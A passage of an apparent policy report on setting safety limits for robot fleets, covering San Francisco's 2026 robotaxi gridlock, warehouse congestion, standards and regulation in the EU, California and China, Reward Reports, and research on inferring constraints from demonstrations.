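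One robotaxi that stops for a few minutes on a wide street does little harm, whereas 300 doing the same can bring a district to a standstill. A minimum requirement that every car pull over would help, but it could be impossible to meet if the whole fleet needed kerb space at once. A fleet limit would therefore have to cover how many cars may enter an area as well as how each one stops.

### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

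On July 4, six and a half months after the blackout, large numbers of Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again, this time without a power outage. More than 100,000 people had come to the north of the city to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in and around the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Waymo confirmed that some ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow, but declined to say how many, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). In CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*, city officials said tow trucks took hours to arrive because they were caught in the same traffic.

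It is much less clear how much the robotaxis contributed to the gridlock. The city's transport agency said its system could not handle the number of people who came. The waterfront neighbourhoods near the bridge have no rail connections. In the opinion piece *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit Behind the July 4th*, Kucera (2026) notes that the agency recorded 41,000 more boardings than on the previous Fourth of July. Fifteen minutes before the show, the agency was telling people not to rely on its shuttle buses, which were full and stuck. A plan for dedicated bus lanes on one street had fallen through, and an emergency blocked an express bus lane on another for part of the evening, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*.

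Other evidence points to Waymo. Police confirmed that at least one automated car was blocking traffic. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a long line of stalled Waymo cars blocked Edie Road, an important connection in the Presidio. In a letter asking the state for tougher standards, the mayor wrote that stalled robotaxis had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

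Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, also blamed Waymo in an email to the city's supervisors. But according to Uber's own data, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 p.m., around the time the fireworks began, so the roads were badly congested before the crowd started to go home. The president of the Board of Supervisors wants the state to consider banning robotaxis during major events, but described the stalled cars as only one part of a "stew of bad things".

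On the available evidence, the crowd and the shortage of public transport would probably have caused long delays even without robotaxis, and stalled robotaxis made the delays worse in at least some places. Nobody has published the measurements needed to work out how much of the delay the robotaxis caused, such as where each one stopped, for how long, and how many vehicles were behind it.

It is also not known why so many cars stayed put. Waymo blamed congestion, crowds and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Many people in the area lost phone service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help. He added that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once in any case. Both explanations are plausible, but Waymo has not confirmed either, so it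 is too early to treat July as a repeat of December's backlog.

A flat battery also turns a temporary delay into a lasting one. Suppose each car in a fleet keeps enough charge to reach its depot in normal traffic, with an hour to spare. In a three-hour jam, all the cars caught in it run flat at about the same time, and each one prolongs the jam for the cars behind it. A reserve that is adequate for one delayed car is inadequate for a fleet stuck in the same street, because the failures are no longer independent.

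For Fleet Week, a naval festival in October 2026, the city's transport agency announced that robotaxis could not enter a large part of the northern waterfront during the day. Uber, Lyft and taxis could still enter. A ban on entry prevents robotaxis from stalling there, however each car behaves, but it also prevents trips that would have gone smoothly.

### Collisions and congestion in warehouses

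A warehouse has an advantage over a city because one operator usually controls all the machines. At the four-robot crossing, a central planner can move all four robots forward at once, so each enters a cell just as another leaves it. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning method that allows this.

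Each robot has a priority. When a robot needs an occupied cell, the occupant temporarily takes on its priority and must move to another cell, pushing another robot out of the way if necessary. If the occupant can't move, the original robot tries a different cell. The method guarantees that every robot eventually reaches its destination if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop, so the guarantee doesn't cover layouts with dead-end aisles.

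Moving in unison removes the deadlock but makes each robot's safety depend on the others. If one of the four fails to start, the robot behind it drives into an occupied cell. A robot that waits until it sees an empty cell avoids this risk but can get stuck.

A count of collisions can be a poor measure of the damage they cause. The British online grocer Ocado runs warehouses in which robots travel close together on top of a large grid and lift crates from the stacks below. On 16 July 2021, three of them collided at its warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. Ocado said the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, but it had to close the warehouse and cancel orders. Its retail business later estimated the lost sales at about £35 million. Ocado gave no reason for the collision in its initial statement, so the fire is not evidence against any particular route-planning method.

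Congestion can reduce output even when nothing collides or stops completely. Suppose a robot takes five minutes per trip on an empty floor, and speeds fall in proportion to the number of robots until 200 of them bring the floor to a standstill. With $n$ robots, the warehouse completes

$$\frac{n}{5}\left(1-\frac{n}{200}\right)$$

trips a minute. The best number is 100 robots, which complete 10. With 150 robots, the figure falls to 7.5, the same as with 50. Each additional robot still makes trips of its own, so its individual record does not reveal that it slows the others by more than it contributes. The useful limit is on the size of the fleet.

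Amazon has tried to reduce congestion by predicting it. In July 2025 it announced DeepFleet, a set of AI models that coordinate its warehouse robots, and said they would make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient. The paper *DeepFleet* (2025) compares four model designs, trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots to predict where robots will go next. The two most promising designs focus on how each robot interacts with its surroundings, and update robots separately instead of all together in fixed steps.

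The 10% figure is Amazon's own, and an average gain in travel does not show how often the robots jam or what happens when they do. A congestion forecast can help a planner route robots around a busy aisle, but a separate constraint has to guarantee that they don't collide or deadlock when the forecast is wrong. Faster travel could also bring pods to the picking stations more quickly and make pickers work faster.

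## Who writes the limits

Setting a limit, such as a cap on the number of robotaxis in a district, requires authority that several bodies usually share. A legislature states a general duty, and a regulator or standards committee turns it into detailed requirements. A manufacturer designs a machine to meet them, an integrator or operator adapts the machine to a site, and an engineer enters the numerical limit.

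### From a law to a number

European law requires the manufacturer of a factory robot to build a machine that does not endanger people. The ISO committee specifies how hard the robot may press on a hand. The manufacturer supplies safety functions, such as a speed limit that the robot cannot override. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20 required functions in the 2025 version of ISO 10218-1, up from a few in 2011. The integrator then works out how fast the arm may move with a particular tool and enters that speed. A factory that assembles its own robot cell from bought parts takes on the integrator's duties, although Nelson Shea warns that such firms may not realise it.

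California's legislature first allowed robotaxi testing on public roads, with a driver, in 2012. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote rules for driverless cars in 2018 and overhauled them on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The same company typically develops the driving software and runs the fleet, so it makes every decision the rules leave open.

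Most of the precise numbers in the DMV's rules govern testing and reporting rather than driving. A company must test a car for 50,000 miles with a driver on board before it can get a driverless permit. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, an average driver would have only 0.2 reportable crashes over that distance. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance of finishing the test without a crash. Meeting the requirement therefore doesn't show that a car is safe, although the test can expose one that drives very badly.

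Companies must also report hard braking during testing to the DMV. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. This threshold determines only which events companies must report, not how hard the car may brake. The requirement does not apply to cars operating under a deployment permit.

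The definition of "vehicle immobilization" matters more for a city. A stop in a traffic lane counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. In San Francisco's blackout, Waymo's cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of their 1,593 long stops, so fewer than 64 of those stops would count. A car that waited an hour for advice and then drove on would not appear in the figures. For each stop that counts, companies must report how long the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time.

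The table shows who makes the main decisions in three settings.

| Decision | Factory robot arm in the EU | Warehouse fleet in the US | Robotaxi fleet in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | EU legislators | Congress, through employers' duty to remove recognised serious hazards | State legislature |
| Detailed requirements | ISO committee | Standards committees for the robots, some states for work quotas | DMV and Public Utilities Commission |
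| Force, speed and distance | ISO committee for contact limits, integrator for speeds | Robot maker and warehouse company | Robotaxi company |
| Pace of work or size of fleet | Factory owner | Warehouse company | Robotaxi company, unless the DMV restricts it |
| Who enters the numbers | Integrator's programmer | Warehouse company's software staff | Robotaxi company's engineers |
| Who bears the harm | Worker beside the arm | Picker at the station | Passengers, other road users and people waiting for an ambulance |

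### How a standards committee works

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as DIN in Germany. They nominate experts to a working group, which writes the standard. Nelson Shea, a compliance officer at the robot maker Universal Robots, has chaired the group responsible for ISO 10218. She says it has 160 members, mostly from industry, including robot makers, integrators, accessory suppliers and companies that use robots. She also lists test laboratories and universities, but does not mention trade unions.

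The experts work towards consensus, which under ISO's rules means that no important group sustains its opposition to a substantial point. The draft then goes to the national bodies, which have one vote each. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries participating in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. If 20 participating countries vote, with 14 in favour and six against, the draft fails because 30% of the votes are against, even though 70% are in favour.

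Companies have no vote, so an industry majority among the experts cannot pass a text on its own. But the experts choose the wording and the numbers that countries vote on, and the same firms are often active in the national bodies' own advisory committees.

Money also affects who takes part. ISO does not pay the experts, so their employers usually cover their time and travel. A robot maker can treat the meetings as product development, whereas a union or a small workshop has to find the money elsewhere. EU law partly corrects for this by giving trade union and consumer organisations some public funding and access to the work of the European standards bodies, though they do not get a vote.

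An industry majority does not necessarily produce lax limits. Accident insurers proposed and paid for the research behind the contact limits, and insurers lose money when workers get hurt. Careful manufacturers also benefit from strict requirements that stop rivals from undercutting them. Nelson Shea says explicit requirements even the playing field. The larger problem may be the committee's scope. It covers the safety of robots and the cells around them, so the committee has little reason to consider how many items an hour a picker can safely handle.

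#### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO cannot compel anyone to follow a standard. In the EU, the European Commission gives approved standards legal effect by listing them in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the law, while one who ignores it has to demonstrate compliance some other way, which is usually slower and riskier. The European standards bodies adopt new versions of ISO 10218 automatically, according to Nelson Shea, but the Commission did not list the robot-applications standard until 19 months after ISO published it.

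The listing was under the EU's Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces on 20 January 2027. Unlike the Directive, which takes effect through each country's own laws, the Regulation applies directly across the EU. It keeps the presumption for listed standards. It also requires an independent body to assess certain products whose safety functions rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour, so manufacturers can no longer judge on their own whether those products comply.

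The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for industrial robots. American and Canadian organisations issue their own versions of ISO 10218, and OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that an employer should have recognised a hazard.

### Should developers choose their own limits?

Developers know things about their systems that regulators do not. Before December 2025, few people outside Waymo would have known that its cars might send confirmation requests at dark traffic signals, so no regulator would have thought to limit the number of requests. Developers can also act faster. A robotaxi company can change its software within days, while the DMV took 20 months to go from first draft to final rules and ISO took nearly eight years to revise its robot standard. A numerical limit written into law may also keep an outdated design in use long after engineers have found a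 safer one.

But a developer gains from a loose limit and often bears little of the loss it causes. In the earlier example of 800 robotaxis and 20 remote assistants, 320 cars stand still when each car needs help every 12 minutes. Doubling the staff would reduce that to about 32. At $30 an hour, 20 more people around the clock would cost $5.3 million a year. If each stopped car loses $30 an hour in fares, the extra staff would save the company about $26,000 in a three-hour outage. The company would need about 200 such outages a year to recover the cost. On-call staff would be cheaper, but a company that considers only its own losses would still hire too few, because it would ignore losses to others, such as the delay to an ambulance.

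The people harmed also have no part in setting the limits. A passenger who dislikes a company's driving can choose another service, but a pedestrian or a patient in an ambulance cannot. Workers have some influence through unions and by threatening to quit, though a warehouse picker rarely knows how the software sets the pace.

Developers do have reasons to avoid spectacular failures. Cruise, a rival of Waymo owned by General Motors, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. The threat of such losses gives companies much less reason to prevent occasional delays of a few minutes, or strain that builds up over years. Knowing about a risk doesn't guarantee that a company will set a limit, either. Amazon's own ergonomists proposed a maximum of 1,940 picks per shift, but the company chose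 other measures.

Developers' knowledge of their systems is a reason to let them propose limits and supply the evidence for them, but not to let them approve their own limits on serious harm to outsiders. In Colorado, Waymo certified its technology as safe by ticking a box, and no public official had a say, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. The state's utilities commission had no application form for automated vehicles, so it licensed the cars as luxury limousines.

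### What San Francisco can and cannot decide

San Francisco has more experience with robotaxis than almost any other city but little power over them. California's DMV and Public Utilities Commission decide whether a company may operate. *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) in San Francisco*, a page from the city's transport agency, SFMTA, states that the agency issues no permits for testing or operation.

The city has some indirect control. It owns the airport, which gave Waymo a three-phase permit: first with a human driver, then without one but carrying only employees, and finally with paying passengers, according to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO*. The city can also close streets, as it did for Fleet Week. A 2024 state law lets emergency officials electronically order companies to keep their cars out of an area. Vehicles must leave within two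 minutes, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. If that means they must be outside the area by then, a car moving at 10 mph can comply only if it starts within a third of a mile of the edge.

According to the California State Assembly, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) asked the state in January 2023 to reject Waymo's plan to carry paying passengers throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about automated cars that had blocked traffic, in some cases for hours. When the DMV began to revise its rules, SFCTA (2024) asked for basic standards, better data and a local role. SFCTA (2025) put performance standards first among its concerns about the next draft. The state created a hotline and the emergency orders, but the city still could not set its own limits.

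#### Mayor Lurie's four tests

In mid-July 2026, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, arguing that the state should judge robotaxis by how they perform in extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones. He summarized his position as "Prove it before you deploy it" (Alvarez, 2026, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules*). Lurie had promoted robotaxis and had opened Market Street, the city's main thoroughfare, to Waymo the year before.

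The left column of the table lists the mayor's four demands, as CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* describes them. The article gives no threshold for any of them, so the right column lists some of the choices that would still have to be made.

| Demand | What a regulator would still have to decide |
|---|---|
| Prevent disabled vehicles from blocking traffic lanes | How many minutes a car may stay there, and whether one that is waiting for advice counts as disabled |
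| Adapt routes and service in real time during emergencies | Who declares an emergency, and whether the company may refuse a request |
| Share live operating data with city officials | Which data, and whether the public may see them |
| Show through testing that vehicles can handle large events | How many cars the test must include, and what counts as a failure |

The fourth demand is the hardest to turn into a test. A single car could pass every exercise and still get stuck when 100 others need the same street or the same remote staff. A realistic test would need a large part of the fleet, heavy traffic and a weak phone signal. A simulation could include all of these, but someone outside the company would have to check its assumptions.

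Waymo replied that it shared the city's goal of safe and accessible transport, and pointed to its service during the NBA All-Star Weekend and the football World Cup, KQED reports. That record is relevant, but its cars had also coped with smaller power cuts before they struggled in the larger one in December. The state transportation department told CBS News that it was preparing a statement. Cycling and street-safety advocates welcomed the letter, and one noted that the robotaxis had struggled on 4 July despite a geofence, a digital boundary meant to manage traffic.

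#### How much power should cities have?

Other cities want more control too. Los Angeles's transport department advised the city council to support bills that would give cities a say over robotaxi services (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*). *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego's transport officials made a similar case in November 2026, after an incident at a trolley station and after the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. In Denver, a Waymo car drove into a farmers' market because it mistook a road closure sign, which someone had moved, for the edge of the road.

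Companies have reasonable objections to local rules. A robotaxi trip can cross several cities, and a car that changed its braking or following distance at each boundary could confuse other drivers. Some local politicians might also use safety rules to protect taxi drivers from competition. These objections apply mainly to rules about how a car drives, and are weaker against a limit on how many robotaxis may enter a few streets during a fireworks show, since the city plans the event, closes the roads and runs the buses. A state could keep control of driving rules and still let cities set such limits.

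Cities would also need data to choose a sensible limit on the number of robotaxis. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, writes that Waymo has classed as confidential much of the data it files with the state, including where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long. Hatlestad campaigns for public transport and opposes robotaxis, but a city without those figures would struggle to tell whether 50 or 500 cars was too many.

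### The Mullin bill

Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the San Francisco area, announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on 28 July 2026. The bill would direct the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to set minimum standards for how automated vehicles deal with emergency services. Companies would have to provide response plans and report safety data, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) and Truck News' *Bill would task NHTSA with creating safety standards for AVs*. The bill would also set up a 24-hour hotline and a process for officials to keep automated vehicles out of an area during an emergency.

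California already has versions of the hotline and the exclusion order, so the bill would change more in states without them. Its effect on cities would depend partly on whether a company could refuse what officials ask. KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026) reports that Mullin described a process for officials to "issue requests", and a request is much weaker than an order when a company has passengers to deliver.

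Lurie supports the bill. Waymo said it supports a federal framework and efforts to standardise how developers work with emergency crews, which is not an endorsement of every provision. Cathy Chase, who leads the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said regulators should compare automated cars with the best drivers rather than average ones. The bill as announced includes no money to train firefighters and police, as Mullin acknowledged.

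### China's national standard and American policy

On 4 August 2026, China released a mandatory national safety standard, GB 44721-2026, for level 3 and level 4 automated driving. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended version from 2024, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). It covers passenger and freight vehicles and includes requirements for remote assistance.

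*China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that vehicles must be at least as safe as a "competent and attentive human driver". Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads. The checks cover the manufacturer's capabilities, its safety case and the results of confirmatory tests. The standard also supplies common test scenarios. China's industry ministry says the standard's technical requirements are more detailed than the UN's.

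China's market regulator and national standards administration approved the mandatory standard, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), but industry did much of the drafting. The main drafting organisations include 18 vehicle makers (among them BYD, Xiaomi, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz), five suppliers of driving technology, and eight parts makers and testing bodies. The standard therefore resembles ISO's voluntary one in who drafts it, and differs mainly in that companies must comply with it.

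In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. States decide who may operate on their roads. California requires permits and a safety case, while at least 26 states are less prescriptive, according to FreightWaves.

Federal regulators are considering whether to drop the steering wheel requirement for fully driverless vehicles, according to Huang's *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (2026). Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA submitted a proposal in May 2026 to adapt the federal brake standard to automated vehicles. These changes would remove obstacles to designs that earlier rules did not anticipate. But the government is also developing new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous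 Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

NHTSA also put pressure on companies without issuing a new rule. According to comotion's *The Trump administration's warning to AV companies*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to developers that repeated interference with emergency crews was a "functional insufficiency", not a rare edge case. By that standard, blocking an ambulance is a safety failure even without a crash.

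At a congressional hearing, Senator Ted Cruz argued that a patchwork of state laws undermines both safety and innovation, according to Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws*. Bryant Walker Smith warned at the same hearing against static standards and said they have to keep rising. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but a badly chosen limit would apply everywhere. State rules allow regulators to compare the results of different limits if the states collect similar data.

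China's approach gives companies more certainty about what they must prove before they sell a car. It does not settle how safe an attentive driver is, and the requirement, as reported, covers how a driving system performs but not how many cars in one fleet may stall at once.

### Reward Reports

A regulator can challenge a limit only if it knows the limit exists. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers of reinforcement learning systems document what a system optimises and why. It argues that the main risks come from how designers specify the task, so checking the system's behaviour afterwards is not enough.

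A Reward Report would record:

- what information the system receives
- which measures of performance the designers considered
- why they chose the system's states, actions and rewards
- what would cause them to revise the report.

The designers would update the report after deployment. Gilbert and colleagues want outside bodies to use these reports to monitor systems in safety-critical areas, so that auditors can check design choices and people can challenge those choices in court.

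For the two robots in the warehouse aisle, a report might state that each collision counts as 1 and that the average total must not exceed 0.1 per run. It would explain that the designers gave hitting a worker the same weight as denting a bin, name the manager who approved this, and require a review after any injury. Many readers of the report would immediately object to the equal weights, but they would be unlikely to find them in the software.

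Under the proposal, designers should also consider what happens when several agents learn together, which makes it useful for fleets. But a report's writers can only disclose choices they noticed. Waymo's engineers might have documented the confirmation requests without realising that hundreds of cars would send them at once. Companies might also withhold important details as trade secrets, and a worker who reads the report still has no power to change the number.

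Gilbert and colleagues later published example Reward Reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control system. The examples show that the format is workable, but demonstrations by its inventors are weak evidence that it would change a company's decisions. Of the documents regulators already require, the safety case is the most similar. A Reward Report would add the system's objective and the alternatives the designers rejected.

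## Learning limits from observed behaviour

Some limits cannot be documented because nobody has put them into words. A careful driver joining a motorway leaves a longer gap in fast traffic on a wet day than in slow traffic on a dry one, but few drivers could write down the formula. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce an alternative, inferring the limit from the behaviour of people or machines that already respect it.

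Constrained reinforcement learning searches for the best behaviour under a given reward and constraint. The inverse version tries to infer the constraint from the reward and examples of good behaviour. Researchers call whoever supplies the examples an expert, and each recorded run a demonstration.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a river crossed by two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but there is a lion on it, so the expert takes the upper one. The program trains in a simulator without the lion, but it can still infer that the lower bridge is off limits because the expert gave up reward to avoid it.

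### A detour round one cell

Suppose a robot crosses a three-by-three grid from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right. The direct route through the centre takes 2 moves, and a detour along the top or bottom row takes 4. We consider only these three routes. The robot loses 1 point per move. In ten demonstrations, the expert takes the top row every time.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume that experts usually, but not always, choose routes with a high reward. If a route $\xi$ obeys the constraint $C$, its probability is

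$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

and otherwise it is zero. $R(\xi)$ is the route's total reward, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the routes that $C$ allows. Banning an attractive route makes $Z$ smaller, so the remaining routes become more probable.

| Cells banned | Chance that one run takes the top row | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1 in 5.3 billion |
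| Centre | 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| Centre and bottom middle | 100% | Certain |
| Top middle | 0% | Impossible |

The constraint with the highest likelihood bans the bottom row as well as the centre, although there is no evidence that the bottom row is dangerous. Without a limit on bans, the method bans everything the expert did not do. Designers therefore penalise each ban, or stop adding bans when another would improve the fit too little.

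The engineer's choice of stopping point, the smallest improvement that justifies a ban, strongly affects how much is forbidden. In the grid, banning the centre raises the average log-likelihood per run by 1.55, and then banning the bottom cell raises it by another 0.69. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 0.01 to 2 for the stopping point. At 2, the method bans nothing. At 1 it bans only the centre, and at 0.5 it bans the bottom cell too.

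In larger problems, a program cannot list every route. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate whether each action is allowed in each state:

1. The program starts with the known reward, the demonstrations and an arbitrary first guess at the constraint.
2. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible within the current constraint.
3. It compares the policy's runs with the expert's. Actions that only the policy takes become more suspect, and actions that the expert takes become less so.
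4. It returns to step 2 and repeats the process for a set number of rounds, or until the policy behaves like the expert.

Training a new policy after every constraint update is slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the constraint several times using runs from the same policy. They reweight those runs to approximate the behaviour of a policy trained under the updated constraint, and train a new policy once the old one becomes too different.

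A policy in training may also break the limit it is supposed to discover, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations from an expert in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program learns how the robot moves from these demonstrations, then generates hypothetical runs that are close to the expert's but would have earned more reward. Since the expert passed up that reward, the program treats those runs as probable violations. Zhang and colleagues report better safety than earlier methods that learn from recorded data, but they tested only simulated robots.

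### Ban, preference or chance

A constraint is identifiable if enough data would distinguish it from all the alternatives. The detour in the grid has at least three explanations, and more data of the same kind can rule out only one of them.

Even with no ban, the formula gives a 21% chance that a run avoids the centre, so a single detour is weak evidence of a ban. Ten detours in a row would happen by chance only about once in 5 million times.

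The expert may simply prefer to avoid the centre, perhaps because the floor there is wet. With a 3-point penalty for crossing it, the direct route would total 5 points and the detour 4, so the expert would usually go round. Ten thousand more demonstrations on the same grid would do little to distinguish this penalty from a ban. But if pallets lengthen both detours to 6 moves, a robot that learned the penalty drives through the centre, while one that learned the ban still goes round. Liu and colleagues make the same argument with two routes of slightly different value. Going round wastes time if the centre is only wet, but driving through could injure someone if a worker is kneeling there.

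The method assumes that agents avoid the centre because it is banned, and this inference depends on having the right reward. If the centre is slow to cross and the reward doesn't account for that, the program will infer a ban when the agents were only taking an efficient route. In a test on recordings of people walking, Scobee and Sastry dealt with this by first learning the reward from people crossing an empty space, then using later recordings to infer the position of an obstacle.

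In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) prove that the true constraint can be identified under strict conditions. This requires as many different experts as there are combinations of state and action, which is 36 for a grid with nine cells and four moves. Each expert must behave optimally and give up some reward because of the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim instead for a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is about as safe.

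### What several tasks add

Demonstrations of different tasks can remove false bans. If the robot in the grid sometimes has to deliver to the bottom middle cell, the expert will drive there, so the program can no longer ban that cell. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but received a penalty for every step it spent inside one. The program had to infer where the walls were from demonstrations of ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. When trained on one task, it inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining the results also failed. When the program learned a single constraint from all ten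 tasks together, it approximately recovered the walls.

The method requires the reward for every task to be known and assumes that all tasks share the same limits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies it to learn control barrier functions, which engineers use in run-time filters.

### Several experts and several agents

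Experts may share the same limits but have different preferences. Shah and colleagues simulated two experts crossing a small grid. One preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but neither could enter water. The program received 20 shuffled, unlabelled runs, ten from each expert. It had to sort the runs into two groups, estimate each group's preferences and find the cells that were off limits to both.

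On a grid of 25 cells, the program's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues. If each cell counts as either banned or allowed, 0.027 means less than one wrong cell per grid, and 0.25 means about six. Sorting the experts into groups explains little of this advantage. In a separate test with 50 repetitions, the error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one. On average, about 13% of the cells that the two-group version banned were safe. It typically banned these because neither expert had gone there.

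Limits are harder to learn when they differ between experts. Suppose a warehouse lets empty robots use a ramp but not loaded ones. Under Scobee and Sastry's method, a constraint may not contradict any demonstration, so a program that pools all the runs will treat the ramp as open to loaded robots too. The program needs data on which robots were loaded, or it must learn a separate constraint for each kind of robot, with fewer runs for each. Liu and colleagues' survey covers methods for both shared and individual constraints.

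Limits are also harder to learn when the agents respond to one another, as drivers do. In the narrow aisle from the start of this report, each robot may enter only when the other is outside. A program that tracks only one robot will find no ban, because that robot sometimes enters and sometimes waits. The rule is a coupled constraint, so it can be detected only from the positions of both robots. This requires far more data. In a grid of nine cells, two robots have 81 combinations of positions and ten robots have about 3.5 billion. The demonstrations will cover only a tiny fraction of these, so a program that treats unvisited combinations as forbidden will infer many bans that do not exist.

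Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, simplify the problem by splitting it in two. Their program first learns how each agent tends to move, then how the agents' choices depend on one another. In a five-agent simulation, it learned from 50 demonstrations to perform about as well as the policy it was imitating. Sun and Murphey call the results preliminary. The program also learns how to behave rather than what is forbidden.

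In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) infer constraints while the robots are moving. Each robot has a run-time filter. Other robots observe the filtered actions and infer the limit from them, so a robot that swerves can alert the others to a hazard without sending a message. They prove that the estimates converge under certain conditions, and that the robots stay safe if their filters begin to act far enough from the hazard. They tested the method in randomised simulations and on four-legged robots. Among these experiments from 2025 and 2026, the hardware tests come closest to practical use, but none was a field deployment.

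### Limits in ordinary language

People can often state a rule in words even if they can't write it as a cost function. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) describes the missing step as a mapping from a sentence, such as "Do not reveal private data", to a cost for each state and action.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built such a mapping for teams of simulated robots. A language model first condenses the rule and removes ambiguity. A second model converts the rule, and a description of each robot's surroundings, into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are. Another language model then answers whether the robot has broken the rule. The predicted cost for robot $i$ at time $t$ is

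$$\hat c_t^{\,i} = v_t^{\,i} \times \text{similarity}(\text{rule},\ \text{surroundings of robot } i)$$

where $v_t^{\,i}$ is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The robots learn from these predictions and never receive the true costs.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn to see what each contributed. These are the results for two four-legged robots in the easiest layout, where the true cost is the number of contacts with hazard zones:

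| Version | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Without the language model that interprets the rule | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| Similarity alone, without the yes-or-no answer | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Without extra training on example rules | 6.3 | 10.5 |

The full system roughly halved the cost for a small loss of reward. Results varied widely, though, by about 4 contacts either way for the full system. With four robots, the system again broke the rules less often than programs given the rule but no predicted costs, although the gap was smaller in the easier layouts.

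The method occasionally outperformed programs that had the true costs. Wang and colleagues suspect that it sometimes wrongly treated risky but rewarding actions, such as passing close to a hazard, as acceptable. The cost in these tests also leaves out collisions between robots, so it does not show whether the robots avoided hitting each other, which is the only kind of rule that depends on both of them.

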